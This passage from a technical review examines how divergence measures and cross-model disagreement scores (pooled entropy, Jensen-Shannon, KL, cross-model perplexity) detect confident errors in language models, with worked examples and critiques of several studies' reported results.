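A significance test helps to decide whether a moderate conflict term could be due to chance. If J models have identical distributions over K answers, twice the total number of samples times the conflict term approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (J − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. With ten samples per model, three such models choosing among four answers would exceed a conflict term of about 0.21 on 5% of questions. For two models and two answers, the same threshold is 0.096. Two models that are 95% confident in opposite answers have a true conflict term of 0.495, so ten samples from each are usually enough to detect their conflict. These thresholds are rough when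 some answers are rare.

We can also estimate the error by resampling, which means drawing new samples from the observed responses, recomputing the score each time and measuring how much it varies. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) points out that this is possible for Jensen-Shannon divergence because the divergence is always finite. But resampling cannot recover an answer that never appeared. If a model gave 1941 ten times, every new sample will contain only 1941.

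McCabe and colleagues estimate the combined probability of unseen answers from the answers that appear exactly once. If only one of ten responses gives an answer that no other response gives, the classical estimate of that probability is about 10%. Their correction combines a similar estimate with NLI scores and makes entropy estimates from ten samples more accurate. For one small Mistral model, it reduced the mean squared error on a set of reading questions from 1.37 to 0.68.

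### Temperature settings

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers with a single token and, at temperature 1, assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible years. At temperature 0.5, these become 0.988 and 0.012.

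Temperature can therefore change the measured conflict a great deal. If two models favour opposite years with these probabilities, their conflict term is 0.368 at temperature 1 and 0.627 at temperature 0.5. Till and colleagues sampled at 0.5, and Yu and colleagues mostly at 1.0, so we cannot compare their scores directly.

The same temperature can produce varied answers from one model and nearly constant answers from another, because training can concentrate some models' probabilities more than others'. Some providers do not let users set the temperature. Yu and colleagues had to use the defaults for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Parikh adds that providers do not always apply the temperature a user requests.

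Treating the share of a model's responses that give an answer as its degree of belief in that answer requires assuming that the two match at the chosen temperature. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. It cannot hold at temperatures of both 0.5 and 1.0 if the two settings give different answer distributions.

Changing the temperature alters the probabilities of single-token answers but not which one is most likely. For longer responses, it can also change which one is most likely. Chejarla asks each model for one answer at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most likely token at every step, and checks whether the answers match. This method takes little compute and largely avoids the problem of unequal temperatures, but it cannot distinguish a confident model from one that gives its answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives.

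### Questions with several correct answers

Suppose we ask two models to name a continent. If model A always answers "Africa" and model B always answers "Asia", the conflict term is 0.693, the maximum for two models, even though both answers are correct. More samples or better grouping would not change the score, because each model is consistent and the two answers differ in meaning.

McCabe and colleagues built their set of 131 questions from cases like this. One question asks for a piece by Beethoven and has several hundred correct answers. They also used a set of biomedical questions, each with between one and 15 reference answers.

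Agreement on such questions is also hard to interpret. When Parikh asked the 105 models to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". "Birch" would have been equally correct, so the agreement shows only that the models share a tendency to answer "oak".

To use disagreement as a sign of error, we need questions with a single correct answer. Sometimes we can rewrite the question, for example by asking for the largest continent instead of any continent. Otherwise, we can ask for the complete list and compare the lists, or check each answer separately.

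### The cost of measurement

Sampling five models ten times each produces 50 responses per question. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, drawing ten samples from each model took about two seconds per question with two small models and about eight seconds with eight models. Computing the scores took a few millionths of a second, but the questions were multiple-choice, which don't need a judge.

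Prices vary with the models and the length of their responses. Chejarla used eight open-weight models and mostly short answers. For 1,000 questions, one answer per question from a single model cost about 7 cents on average, one from each of two models cost 14 cents, and five from each of two models cost 71 cents. Ten answers per question from a single model also cost 71 cents, so splitting a fixed number of answers between two models did not raise the average cost.

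Grouping free text can require more model calls than generating it. Thirty responses form 435 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 870 calls. Eighty responses take 6,320. Bouchard and colleagues reduce the number of calls by comparing each new response with only one representative of each group. With 30 responses and four groups, this takes fewer than 120 comparisons, or 240 calls if we check both directions. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) first uses embeddings to find the most similar texts and checks only those, which also takes fewer calls but can miss a match between differently worded answers. Identical responses can be grouped without a check.

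If the total number of samples is fixed, adding models leaves fewer for each. Till and colleagues divide about 40 responses per question evenly among the models. With four possible answers, the formula above gives a bias in the conflict term of about 0.04 nats for two models with 20 samples each, but 0.26 nats for eight models with five each. A larger group may include a model that gives the right answer, but it needs more samples in total before we can trust small differences in its conflict score.

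## Experiments that compare the four divergences

The choice between KL, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and Wasserstein matters in practice only if it changes which errors a system detects or which answers it gives. Sun and colleagues tested all four in one system and found a large advantage for KL, but the procedure they describe cannot produce that advantage. Other studies compare fewer measures, and most find smaller differences.

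### How well Collaborative Entropy detects errors

Sun and colleagues used three small models, all now more than two years old: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models answered 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 200 questions about Wikipedia articles from SQuAD. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Score | Llama and Qwen | Llama, Qwen and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Entropy (CoE) | 0.683 | 0.772 |
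| Mean semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Conflict term alone | 0.661 | 0.716 |

With equal weights, CoE is the same as the pooled entropy, so the table supports using pooled entropy instead of either of its two parts. With only two models, though, the evidence is weak. If about 80 of the 200 answers were wrong, which fits the models' accuracy, the standard error for an AUROC of 0.683 is about 0.04 by a standard approximation, so CoE's lead of 0.013 over semantic entropy could easily be due to chance. The paper also lists an AUROC of 0.666 for CoE's first term, although it describes this term as numerically equal to the mean semantic entropy, which scored 0.670.

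The lead of 0.085 with three models is more convincing. It is about 1.7 standard errors if the errors in the two AUROCs are independent, and more if they are positively correlated, which is likely because both scores use the same questions. Adding Mistral may also have changed which answers counted as right or wrong, but it raised semantic entropy's AUROC by only 0.017.

On SQuAD, CoE reached an AUROC of 0.878 with three models. The models were right on only 5% to 22.5% of these questions, depending on the model and whether the questions came from the training or validation set. Each SQuAD question normally comes with a passage that contains the answer, so accuracy this low suggests the models did not receive the passages or the marking was strict. At an accuracy of 10%, 200 questions yield only 20 right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

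A group of two Llama, two Qwen and two Mistral models had a lower AUROC of 0.811. If these were two copies of each original model, the drop of 0.067 is surprising, because duplicating every model changes neither the pooled distribution nor the mean entropy, so CoE should stay the same except for sampling error. The drop may therefore indicate how much the results vary between runs, although a change in how the group's answers were marked could also explain it.

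The evidence from selective prediction is weaker. Sun and colleagues conclude that CoE leads on both AUROC and AURAC, the average accuracy as a system declines more questions. But they call its rejection accuracy on SQuAD only "competitive". On TriviaQA with two models, they report that rejection accuracy stayed above 0.58 at every rejection level. This doesn't show a benefit, because Llama alone answered at least 65% of the questions correctly without declining any.

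### The reported advantage of KL

Sun and colleagues compared the divergences by running a coordination procedure with each of the four measures in the conflict term, then measuring the accuracy of Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA. The procedure adjusts the models' distributions and weights without retraining them.

| Measure | Reported accuracy gain | Conflict term for two certain, opposed models |
|---|---|---|
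| KL | 39.0% | 0.693 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 27.5% | 0.216 |
| Hellinger | 23.0% | 0.541 |
| Wasserstein, with answers one unit apart | 20.5% | 0.5 |

The last column follows from the formulas. Each model gives all its probability to one answer, and the pool gives half to each.

Sun and colleagues attribute KL's larger gain to its direction, from each model to the pool. They argue that symmetric measures underestimate the conflict caused by one model that confidently disagrees with the others. As further evidence, they report that only KL brought CoE close to its theoretical minimum, while the other measures left it much higher.

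The CoE values left by different measures are not comparable, because each measure has its own scale. If the two models were certain of different answers on 40% of the questions and agreed on the rest, the same disagreement would give an average CoE of 0.277 with KL, 0.086 with Jensen-Shannon, 0.216 with Hellinger and 0.2 with Wasserstein. KL gives the largest value in this example, but Sun and colleagues report the opposite order, with KL leaving the smallest value.

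### Why the printed procedure cannot favour KL

The coordination procedure has four steps:

1. Give each model the same weight, sample several responses from each, and sort them into shared semantic clusters.
2. Replace each model's distribution with complete certainty in its most common answer.
3. Multiply each model's weight by 1 minus its entropy, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
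4. Recompute the pool and CoE. Stop if CoE has changed by less than a small threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.

The divergence affects only step 4, where it helps determine when to stop. By step 3, every model is certain and has zero entropy, so the procedure multiplies each weight by 1 and the weights stay equal. Repeating the steps changes nothing. All four measures therefore lead to the same distributions and weights.

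Models A and B, which give 95% of their probability to 1941 and 1942 respectively, illustrate this. With KL, CoE starts at 0.693. Step 2 makes both models certain, which removes the mean entropy of 0.199 but raises the conflict term from 0.495 to 0.693. CoE therefore stays at 0.693, and the procedure stops after one pass. With Jensen-Shannon, CoE falls from 0.341 to 0.216 on the first pass, and the procedure needs a second pass to confirm that CoE has settled. In both cases, A ends up certain of 1941 and B of 1942, each with a weight of one half.

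The procedure also does not specify how to choose a final answer. It outputs only each model's distribution and the final CoE. If a system chose the answer with the highest pooled probability, there would be a tie whenever the two models disagreed. Breaking ties at random would give, on average, the mean of the two models' accuracies, which is no better than picking one of the models at random. For Llama and Qwen, that mean is about 61% or 62.5%, depending on the set of questions.

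Random tie-breaking could produce small differences between measures. If the models' errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 95 of the 200 questions. The difference in accuracy between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. Chance could explain the gaps of 4.5 points between Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger and 2.5 points between Hellinger and Wasserstein. It is less likely to explain the 7-point gap between Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein, which is about two standard deviations. KL's lead of 11.5 points over Jensen-Shannon and the overall gains are too large to explain this way.

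Sun and colleagues may have run a different procedure from the one they printed. They report about four passes with a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁴ and seven with 10⁻⁸, but the printed steps never need more than two. A procedure that changed the distributions or weights gradually would fit those figures better, and the paper mentions gradient ascent as a possible replacement for step 2.

Another natural change would be to compute the weights from the models' original entropies. On a question with two possible answers, a model with 95% self-consistency has an entropy of 0.199 nats and one with 60% has an entropy of 0.673, so their weights would become 0.71 and 0.29. The system would then choose the more consistent model's answer. With two models, the choice of divergence would still make no difference, because the more consistent model would lead after the first pass and further passes could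 only increase its lead. A and B would remain tied because their entropies are equal. The formula also gives a negative weight when the entropy is above 1, as it is for three equally likely answers (1.099 nats).

None of the four measures can identify which of two equally weighted models is right when each is certain of a different answer, because both models get the same score. Choosing the right answer requires other information, such as a third model, a source document or each model's past accuracy.

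### Conflicting accuracy figures

The paper's accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. All the figures in the table are for Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA.

| Setting | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone, training and validation questions | 65% and 67.5% |
| Qwen alone, training and validation questions | 60% and 55% |
| Both models, with different stopping thresholds | 65% to 70% |
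| Both models, with different sampling temperatures | 92% to 95% |
| Both models, with four and eight responses from each | 81.9% and 96.0% |

The four reported gains, from 20.5% to 39.0%, are all multiples of 0.5%, as we would expect for percentage points on 200 questions. But adding 39 points to Llama's own accuracy would give more than 100%. Adding 39 points to Qwen's would give 94% or 99%, far above the 65% to 70% in the third row. If 39% is instead a relative gain, a final accuracy of 65% to 70% implies a starting accuracy of 47% to 50%, lower than either model's own accuracy.

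An accuracy of 96% is also implausibly high for a system that can only choose between the two models' favoured answers. If the models' errors were independent, at least one model would be right on about 86% of the questions, so even a system that always picked the better answer could not exceed 86%. Language models tend to make some of the same errors, which would lower this limit. The experiments may have used different prompts. The paper describes them as using 200 "samples", "shots" or "in-context examples", and the last two terms normally refer to worked examples in the prompt.

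The reported CoE values have similar problems. In the experiment with different stopping thresholds, CoE ended between 0.88 and 0.94 for the same two models. These values are far from zero, the minimum that KL supposedly almost reached, and they exceed 0.693 nats, the most that two certain models can produce. If the unit is bits, the maximum is 1, and a mean of 0.88 would require the models to favour different answers on 88% of the questions. But given their accuracies, both models must be right on at least 22.5% of the questions, so they can disagree on at most 77.5%, unless the clustering splits correct answers.

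The paper's code might explain these discrepancies. It was promised after acceptance, but the paper's listing on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, does not link to any code. As of early December 2026, neither the code nor a later version of the paper seems to have appeared. Until one does, the reported gains are not good evidence for preferring KL. A more informative test would keep the sampled answers fixed, calculate the conflict term with each measure, and compare the AUROCs without coordination.

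### When the measures give similar results

Studies of whole groups of responses suggest that the bounded measures often lead to the same conclusions. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) adapted small language models to imitate online communities, such as Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers. They suppressed the models' knowledge of particular events and measured whether the models still reacted to news of those events as the real communities had. Each community and each version of a model had a distribution over types of reaction, such as disputing a report or demanding evidence.

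Gerard and colleagues compared 15 pairs of distributions using several measures. Jensen-Shannon had a correlation of 0.999 with Hellinger, 0.968 with total variation and 0.951 with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of probabilities. They concluded that their findings would have been nearly identical with any of these measures.

Jensen-Shannon divergence closely matches Hellinger distance partly because, for similar distributions, its value in nats is almost equal to the square of the Hellinger distance. When two models each give 60% to opposite answers, for example, both the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are 0.020. The two values differ more when the models disagree strongly. At 95% confidence in opposite answers, Jensen-Shannon is 0.495 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.564.

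*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used total variation and Jensen-Shannon to compare models' labels for political speech with human labels. The two measures never ranked any two comparisons in opposite orders. With broad categories, the total variation and Jensen-Shannon values were 0.33 and 0.25 for GPT-5, 0.36 and 0.29 for gpt-oss-120B, 0.40 and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.42 and 0.34 for Qwen-2.5. With finer categories, each measure produced one tie that the other did not.

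The result is similar for newer models. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave people and models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families puzzles with several valid solutions and compared how often each solution appeared. Whether measured by total variation, Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger, every pair of model families was closer together than any model family was to the people.

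These three studies do not establish which measure best detects errors. They compare distributions for whole groups or averages over many items, but an error detector has to rank individual questions. Differences between the measures on single questions, such as KL and Hellinger giving a high score to one stray response, can disappear in an average. The puzzles also have several correct solutions, so a difference between two distributions does not mean that either source is wrong.

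### KL and Jensen-Shannon across rewordings

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge*, found a clearer difference between KL and Jensen-Shannon. They wanted to detect when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, so that a system could look up the answer. They gave one model two wordings of the same question and measured how far apart the resulting distributions were at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation.

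Two questions, each asked in two wordings, illustrate the comparison. When asked where the father of the caliph Yazid III died, the model correctly answered "Damascus" both times. When asked where the director of a Polish film had graduated, it answered "University of Warsaw" for one wording and "Poland" for the other. The correct answer was the National Film School in Łódź. Jensen-Shannon divergence rose sharply in the middle layers for the invented answers and stayed lower for the correct ones. KL divergence was high in the middle layers for both, so it did not distinguish them.

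Sui and colleagues attribute this to KL's asymmetry and lack of an upper limit. Rewording a question can change the probabilities of many unlikely tokens even if the model can answer correctly, and KL is very sensitive to these changes. This explanation is plausible, but two questions are too few to measure how often either method works. The stated threshold is also puzzling because the method flags an answer when Jensen-Shannon exceeds 1.0, but the paper gives the measure's range as 0 to 1. On that scale, the method could never flag an answer.

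The test also compares a model only with itself. If model B answered 1942 to every wording of the question about the war, its distributions could stay close together and the test would not detect the error.

### Counting tokens on which models diverge

The most direct evidence on how KL and Jensen-Shannon perform as error detectors comes from *Probability Is Not Enough* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who have released their code. Their method, Divergent Token Confidence, compares two models at each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem:

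1. One model writes the solution.
2. A smaller model from the same family reads it. At each token, both models receive the same text so far and assign probabilities to the next token.
3. The software calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these probabilities and counts the tokens at which it exceeds a threshold.
4. A simple formula converts the count into a confidence score. The score starts at 0.95, falls by 0.09 for each divergent token and stays at 0.05 from the tenth onwards.

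A solution with three divergent tokens therefore gets a confidence of 0.68. Each pair of models comes from one family, which avoids incompatible vocabularies. The models are compared on the same text, so earlier differences in wording do not affect later comparisons. But they can still prefer different wordings for the next step, so a divergent token does not always reflect a disagreement about the mathematics.

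Li and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model family, using 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma3. These must be in bits, because Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.693 nats and the Gemma3 threshold is higher than that. If two models each give 95% probability to a different token and 5% to the other model's token, their divergence is 0.714 bits, which would count as divergent for either Qwen family but not for Gemma3.

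In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempted problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Between 97% and 99% of its solutions were right when they contained no divergent tokens, compared with 24% to 29% when they contained 11 or more. Longer solutions offer more opportunities for divergence, but length explains only part of this pattern. When the researchers divided the number of divergent tokens by the solution's length, accuracy still fell from at least 97% in the tenth of solutions with the lowest rates to between 45% and 54% in the tenth with the highest.

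Across eight models and four sets of problems, the count alone had an average AUROC of 0.753, slightly better than three standard scores based on the writing model's own token probabilities, which averaged between 0.727 and 0.738. Combining the count with the average token probability raised the AUROC to 0.808, so the second model added useful information.

The reported improvement in calibration is larger but harder to interpret. The average expected calibration error was 13.0 percentage points for the count and between 32.7 and 42.4 for the standard scores. However, the researchers calculated it on a sample they had selected to contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. On such a sample, a method that always reported 50% confidence would have a calibration error of zero without being able to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

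This balancing can make overconfidence look smaller or larger than it would in ordinary use. The average token probability of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was about 95% on both MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of competition problems. That is 45 points higher than its accuracy in the balanced samples. The model's actual accuracy was 76% on MATH-500, which makes the probability about 19 points too high, and 13% on AIME24, which makes it about 82 points too high.

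The method can also score a model whose token probabilities are unavailable, by having two other models read its solutions. Li and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V3.2 with two Qwen2.5 models as readers. On the balanced samples, the method was again much better calibrated than DeepSeek's stated confidence, but its ranking was often worse. On AIME25, a later set of competition problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.868, and the count had 0.735 on the same solutions. Combining the two gave 0.877.

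An appendix replaces Jensen-Shannon with KL in each direction, using the same models and counting method. With all three measures, calibration was best at an intermediate threshold, and AUROC was higher where calibration was better. The best threshold for KL was higher and varied more from model to model. Jensen-Shannon's main advantage in this setting is that one threshold works across more models.

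## How well disagreement between models detects confident errors

Two models can disagree even when the one we want to check is right, so disagreement is a useful warning only if it is more common when that model is wrong. Studies have tested this with different scores and for different kinds of error. Some try to detect one model's errors, and others try to detect errors in an answer chosen by a group of models.

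### Comparing answers between and within models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample answers from the model they want to check (the tested model) and from several comparison models. They then measure how similar the answers are in meaning. Their disagreement score is

D = S_within − S_between

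where S_within is the average similarity of two answers from the tested model, and S_between is the average similarity of one answer from the tested model and one from a comparison model. The subtraction is meant to keep the tested model's own variability from counting as disagreement.

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same year and 0 otherwise. Model B, which favours 1942, is tested against a single comparison model, A. Two answers from B match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. An answer from B matches one from A with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The disagreement score is the difference between these, 0.810. If A also gave 1942 in 95% of its answers, both probabilities would be 0.905 and the score would be zero.

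The score can be negative. Suppose the tested model gives 1941 in 60% of its answers and 1942 in 40%. Two of its answers match with probability 0.52, but an answer from it matches one from A with probability 0.59, because A nearly always gives 1941. The score is then −0.07. The score can also be zero when the two models' distributions differ. If the tested model splits evenly between the two years, its answers match each other and A's answers equally often, half of the time.

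To get a total score, Hamidieh and colleagues add the variability within the tested model, 1 − S_within. The similarity within the model then cancels:

(1 − S_within) + (S_within − S_between) = 1 − S_between

With the simple similarity used here, the total is the probability that the tested model and a comparison model give different answers. It is 0.905 for B and 0.41 for the model that splits 60 to 40.

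The main experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. The researchers computed the total score from two answers by each of the five models and the variability from ten answers by the tested model, so that both scores used the same number of samples. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

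| Task | Variability within the tested model | Disagreement alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions within a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| NQ-open (questions from search users) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
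| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On every task, the total had a higher average AUROC than variability alone. Disagreement alone was often close to chance. This may be because a model whose answers vary has a low S_within, which lowers its disagreement score even though such answers are often wrong. The model that splits 60 to 40 gets a negative score even though 40% of its answers are wrong. Adding the variability back removes this problem.

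The gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA is better supported than those of 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation, because each model made between 29 and 42 errors on the 100 HotpotQA questions but only three to nine on each of the other two tasks. With five errors among 100 answers, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12. For translation, an appendix also lists far lower averages, 0.32 for variability and 0.38 for the total, which don't match the paper's results for the individual models.

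To test confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and selected the 5% of cases in which the tested model's answers varied least. In this group, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. When they divided all cases into thirds by variability, disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones best in the least variable third. The pattern was similar when they analyzed models and tasks separately. Some earlier methods use a second model only when the first is uncertain, so they would skip the cases in which comparing models is most informative.

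Sampling the tested model more often helped less than adding answers from other models. On TriviaQA, going from five to 20 answers raised the average AUROC of variability from 0.74 to 0.77, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89. The size of this advantage is uncertain because, with two answers per model, the total score reached 0.87 in this comparison but only 0.82 in the main experiment.

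The similarity measure also matters. The main experiments used embeddings. When the researchers instead used a model that judges whether one answer implies another, the total score's average AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while variability's stayed at 0.77. We would expect this if embeddings hide some contradictions between models.

The method also helped with two larger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, less clearly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the total score had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for variability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the total score had an AUROC of 0.58, not far above chance, compared with 0.53 for variability. Both models are several generations old.

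### Why unique answers help

Disagreement between models detects confident errors best when correct answers all match and wrong answers vary from model to model. This is true of questions whose answer is a year, but not of summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can differ.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared tasks by how often the models were right on the same questions. The AUROC of disagreement was higher on tasks with more of this overlap (a correlation of 0.72). It was lower on tasks where picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have gained more over the best single model (−0.72). On those tasks, the models tended to be right on different questions, so a model that was right often disagreed with models that were wrong. These correlations come from only about ten tasks, and two of the tasks with the most overlap are the ones with very few errors.

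Disagreement can also be misleading when the tested model is better than the comparison models. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, at 69%, but its disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.35, meaning the score tended to be higher when Llama was right. Adding it to Llama's variability lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Similarly, Qwen produced acceptable summaries 48% of the time, while no other model exceeded 20%, and its disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.31. Disagreement can still help when the tested model is stronger, however. On TriviaQA, comparison with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

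The comparison models must also make different errors from the tested model. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried more complex ways of choosing them but found that using models from different companies worked best. One alternative was to compare the tested model with copies of itself that had random noise added to their parameters. This sometimes helped, but less than using other companies' models.

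*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested another kind of near-copy, made by storing the same small model's parameters with fewer digits. Disagreement between the original and the copy detected errors only slightly better than the original's own entropy. Asking the original again with the answer options in a different order helped more. Copies of one model have learned the same facts and mistakes, so if the original is confident in a wrong answer, a copy usually will be too. When a copy does disagree, the cause may be damage from the compression.

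### Measuring one model's surprise at another's answer

Gorbett and Jana need only one answer from the tested model and none from the second. The second model reads the question together with the answer, and the software records the probability that it gives to each token of the answer. Cross-model perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

CMP = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln q(t)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and q(t) is the probability that the second model gives to token t, given the question and the earlier tokens. If B answers "1942" as a single token and A gives that token a probability of 5%, CMP is 1/0.05 = 20. If B had answered "1941", which A gives a probability of 95%, CMP would be 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05. The second model can divide the text into its own tokens, so the two vocabularies don't have to match.

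We can work out what the score measures by drawing the answer at random from the first model's distribution p. On average, the surprise of the second model, with distribution q, is

−Σ p(a) ln q(a) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

As in the derivation of the entropy identity, the expected surprise is the answering model's entropy plus the KL divergence from that model to the one scoring its answers. When the answering model is confident, its entropy is low, so almost all of the expected surprise is KL. When A scores B's answers, the expected surprise is 0.199 + 2.650 = 2.849 nats, and KL makes up 93% of it. If B always answered 1942, its entropy would be zero, and all of A's surprise, 2.996 nats, would be KL.

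In practice, Gorbett and Jana use the single answer that the first model produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. If the first model is fully certain, the logarithm of CMP equals the expected surprise of the whole answer divided by its number of tokens. The score avoids the infinite KL estimates that sampled answers can produce, because a language model gives every token some probability.

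Expected surprise, the total score of Hamidieh and colleagues, and pooled entropy each add a measure of uncertainty, either the first model's or the group's, to a measure of disagreement. For A and B, the sums are 0.199 + 2.650 for surprise, 0.095 + 0.810 for the total score and 0.199 + 0.495 for pooled entropy. Surprise gives disagreement the most weight because KL divergence has no upper limit.

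Gorbett and Jana also test cross-model entropy, the second model's average entropy at the positions of the answer's tokens. For a one-token answer, this score cannot detect a confident disagreement because it measures only the second model's uncertainty before the answer is given. After the question, A's entropy is 0.199 nats whether B answers 1941 or 1942. In longer answers, the tokens the first model has already written can change the second model's entropy at later positions.

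### Where the second model's surprise works

Results on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where answers are one token long, fit this analysis. Across 15 pairs of small models, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for cross-model entropy and 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The largest gain was for OLMo-7B, whose own entropy was no better than chance. When Qwen-7B scored OLMo's answers, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.90.

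Gorbett and Jana then sorted the questions into four groups by whether each of the two models was right. Llama-3-8B's average perplexity on OLMo's answers was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both models were right. OLMo's own entropy was practically the same in all four groups. On TriviaQA, Qwen's average perplexity on Llama's answers was about 46,000 when only Llama was wrong and 97 when both were right. Perplexity is an exponential, so a few extremely surprising answers can dominate these averages. The AUROC is a better guide to how well the score separates individual answers.

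Gorbett and Jana conclude that, on MMLU, differences in training matter more than having a stronger second model, because the AUROC was unrelated to the gap in accuracy between the two models. But the AUROC depended heavily on the second model's own accuracy. In the 11 pairs whose second model answered at least 62% of the questions correctly, the AUROC averaged 0.78 and was never below 0.69. In the four pairs with a weaker second model, it averaged only 0.57. The gap obscures this because a second model can be far more accurate than a very poor first model and still have low accuracy. The two pairs from a single family also did well, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.84, so the second model doesn't have to come from a different developer if it is clearly better.

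On TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity was less useful. When the models received a passage containing the answer, its mean AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.73 for the first model's own entropy. Without the passage, the figures were 0.75 and 0.78. The worst result came from Mistral-7B with Qwen-7B as the second model. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 65%, but cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.85.

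Gorbett and Jana attribute this failure to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. If both lack the same fact, the second model may assign a high probability to the first one's wrong answer. The wording of the answers may matter at least as much. Even Mistral's perplexity on its own answers had an AUROC of just 0.30, which means that it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A right answer can have a high perplexity if it is phrased unusually, and Gorbett and Jana list this sensitivity to phrasing as a limitation. Cross-model entropy, which depends less on the exact words, still had an AUROC of 0.77 for this pair.

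In long answers, averaging over many tokens can also hide the one that is wrong. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the second model gives 99 of them a probability of 95% and the wrong one a probability of 5%. The perplexity is 1.08, barely above the 1.05 of a solution without the error. This may be why cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of only 0.62 on GSM8K, where solutions were up to 256 tokens long, compared with 0.58 for the first model's own entropy. Scoring only the final number didn't help. It lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62 on the eight model pairs for which Gorbett and Jana tried it.

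### What costlier comparisons add

Gorbett and Jana compared their scores with other methods that need no answer key, using pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points. The simplest method is to check whether the second model gives the same answer to the question. Another is to ask the second model whether the first model's answer is correct.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
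|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the second model whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Checking whether the two answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Checking whether the two models' answers match did best on three of the four sets and was a close second on the fourth. On MMLU it takes almost no extra computation, because the second model has to produce only one token. Its advantage is largest on GSM8K, where the second model has to write its own full solution. Solving the problem independently is evidently more informative there than reading the first model's solution, although it takes much more computing time.

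The figure of 0.90 on GSM8K is high partly because the second model was often much more accurate than the first. When Qwen-7B, which solved 90% of the problems, checked a Llama model that solved 37%, the AUROC was 0.985. With a gap that large, a user would do better to take Qwen's answer and ignore Llama's. In the two GSM8K pairs whose accuracies differed by less than ten points, checking whether the models' answers matched worked about as well as semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.92 versus 0.88 in one pair and 0.82 versus 0.83 in the other.

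### Pooled entropy and conflict in vision-language models

Yu and colleagues tested more recent models, specifically vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used CUSP, which splits pooled entropy into mean entropy and the conflict term. They used the scores to detect errors in the group's answer, which is the one with the highest pooled probability, rather than in one tested model's answer.

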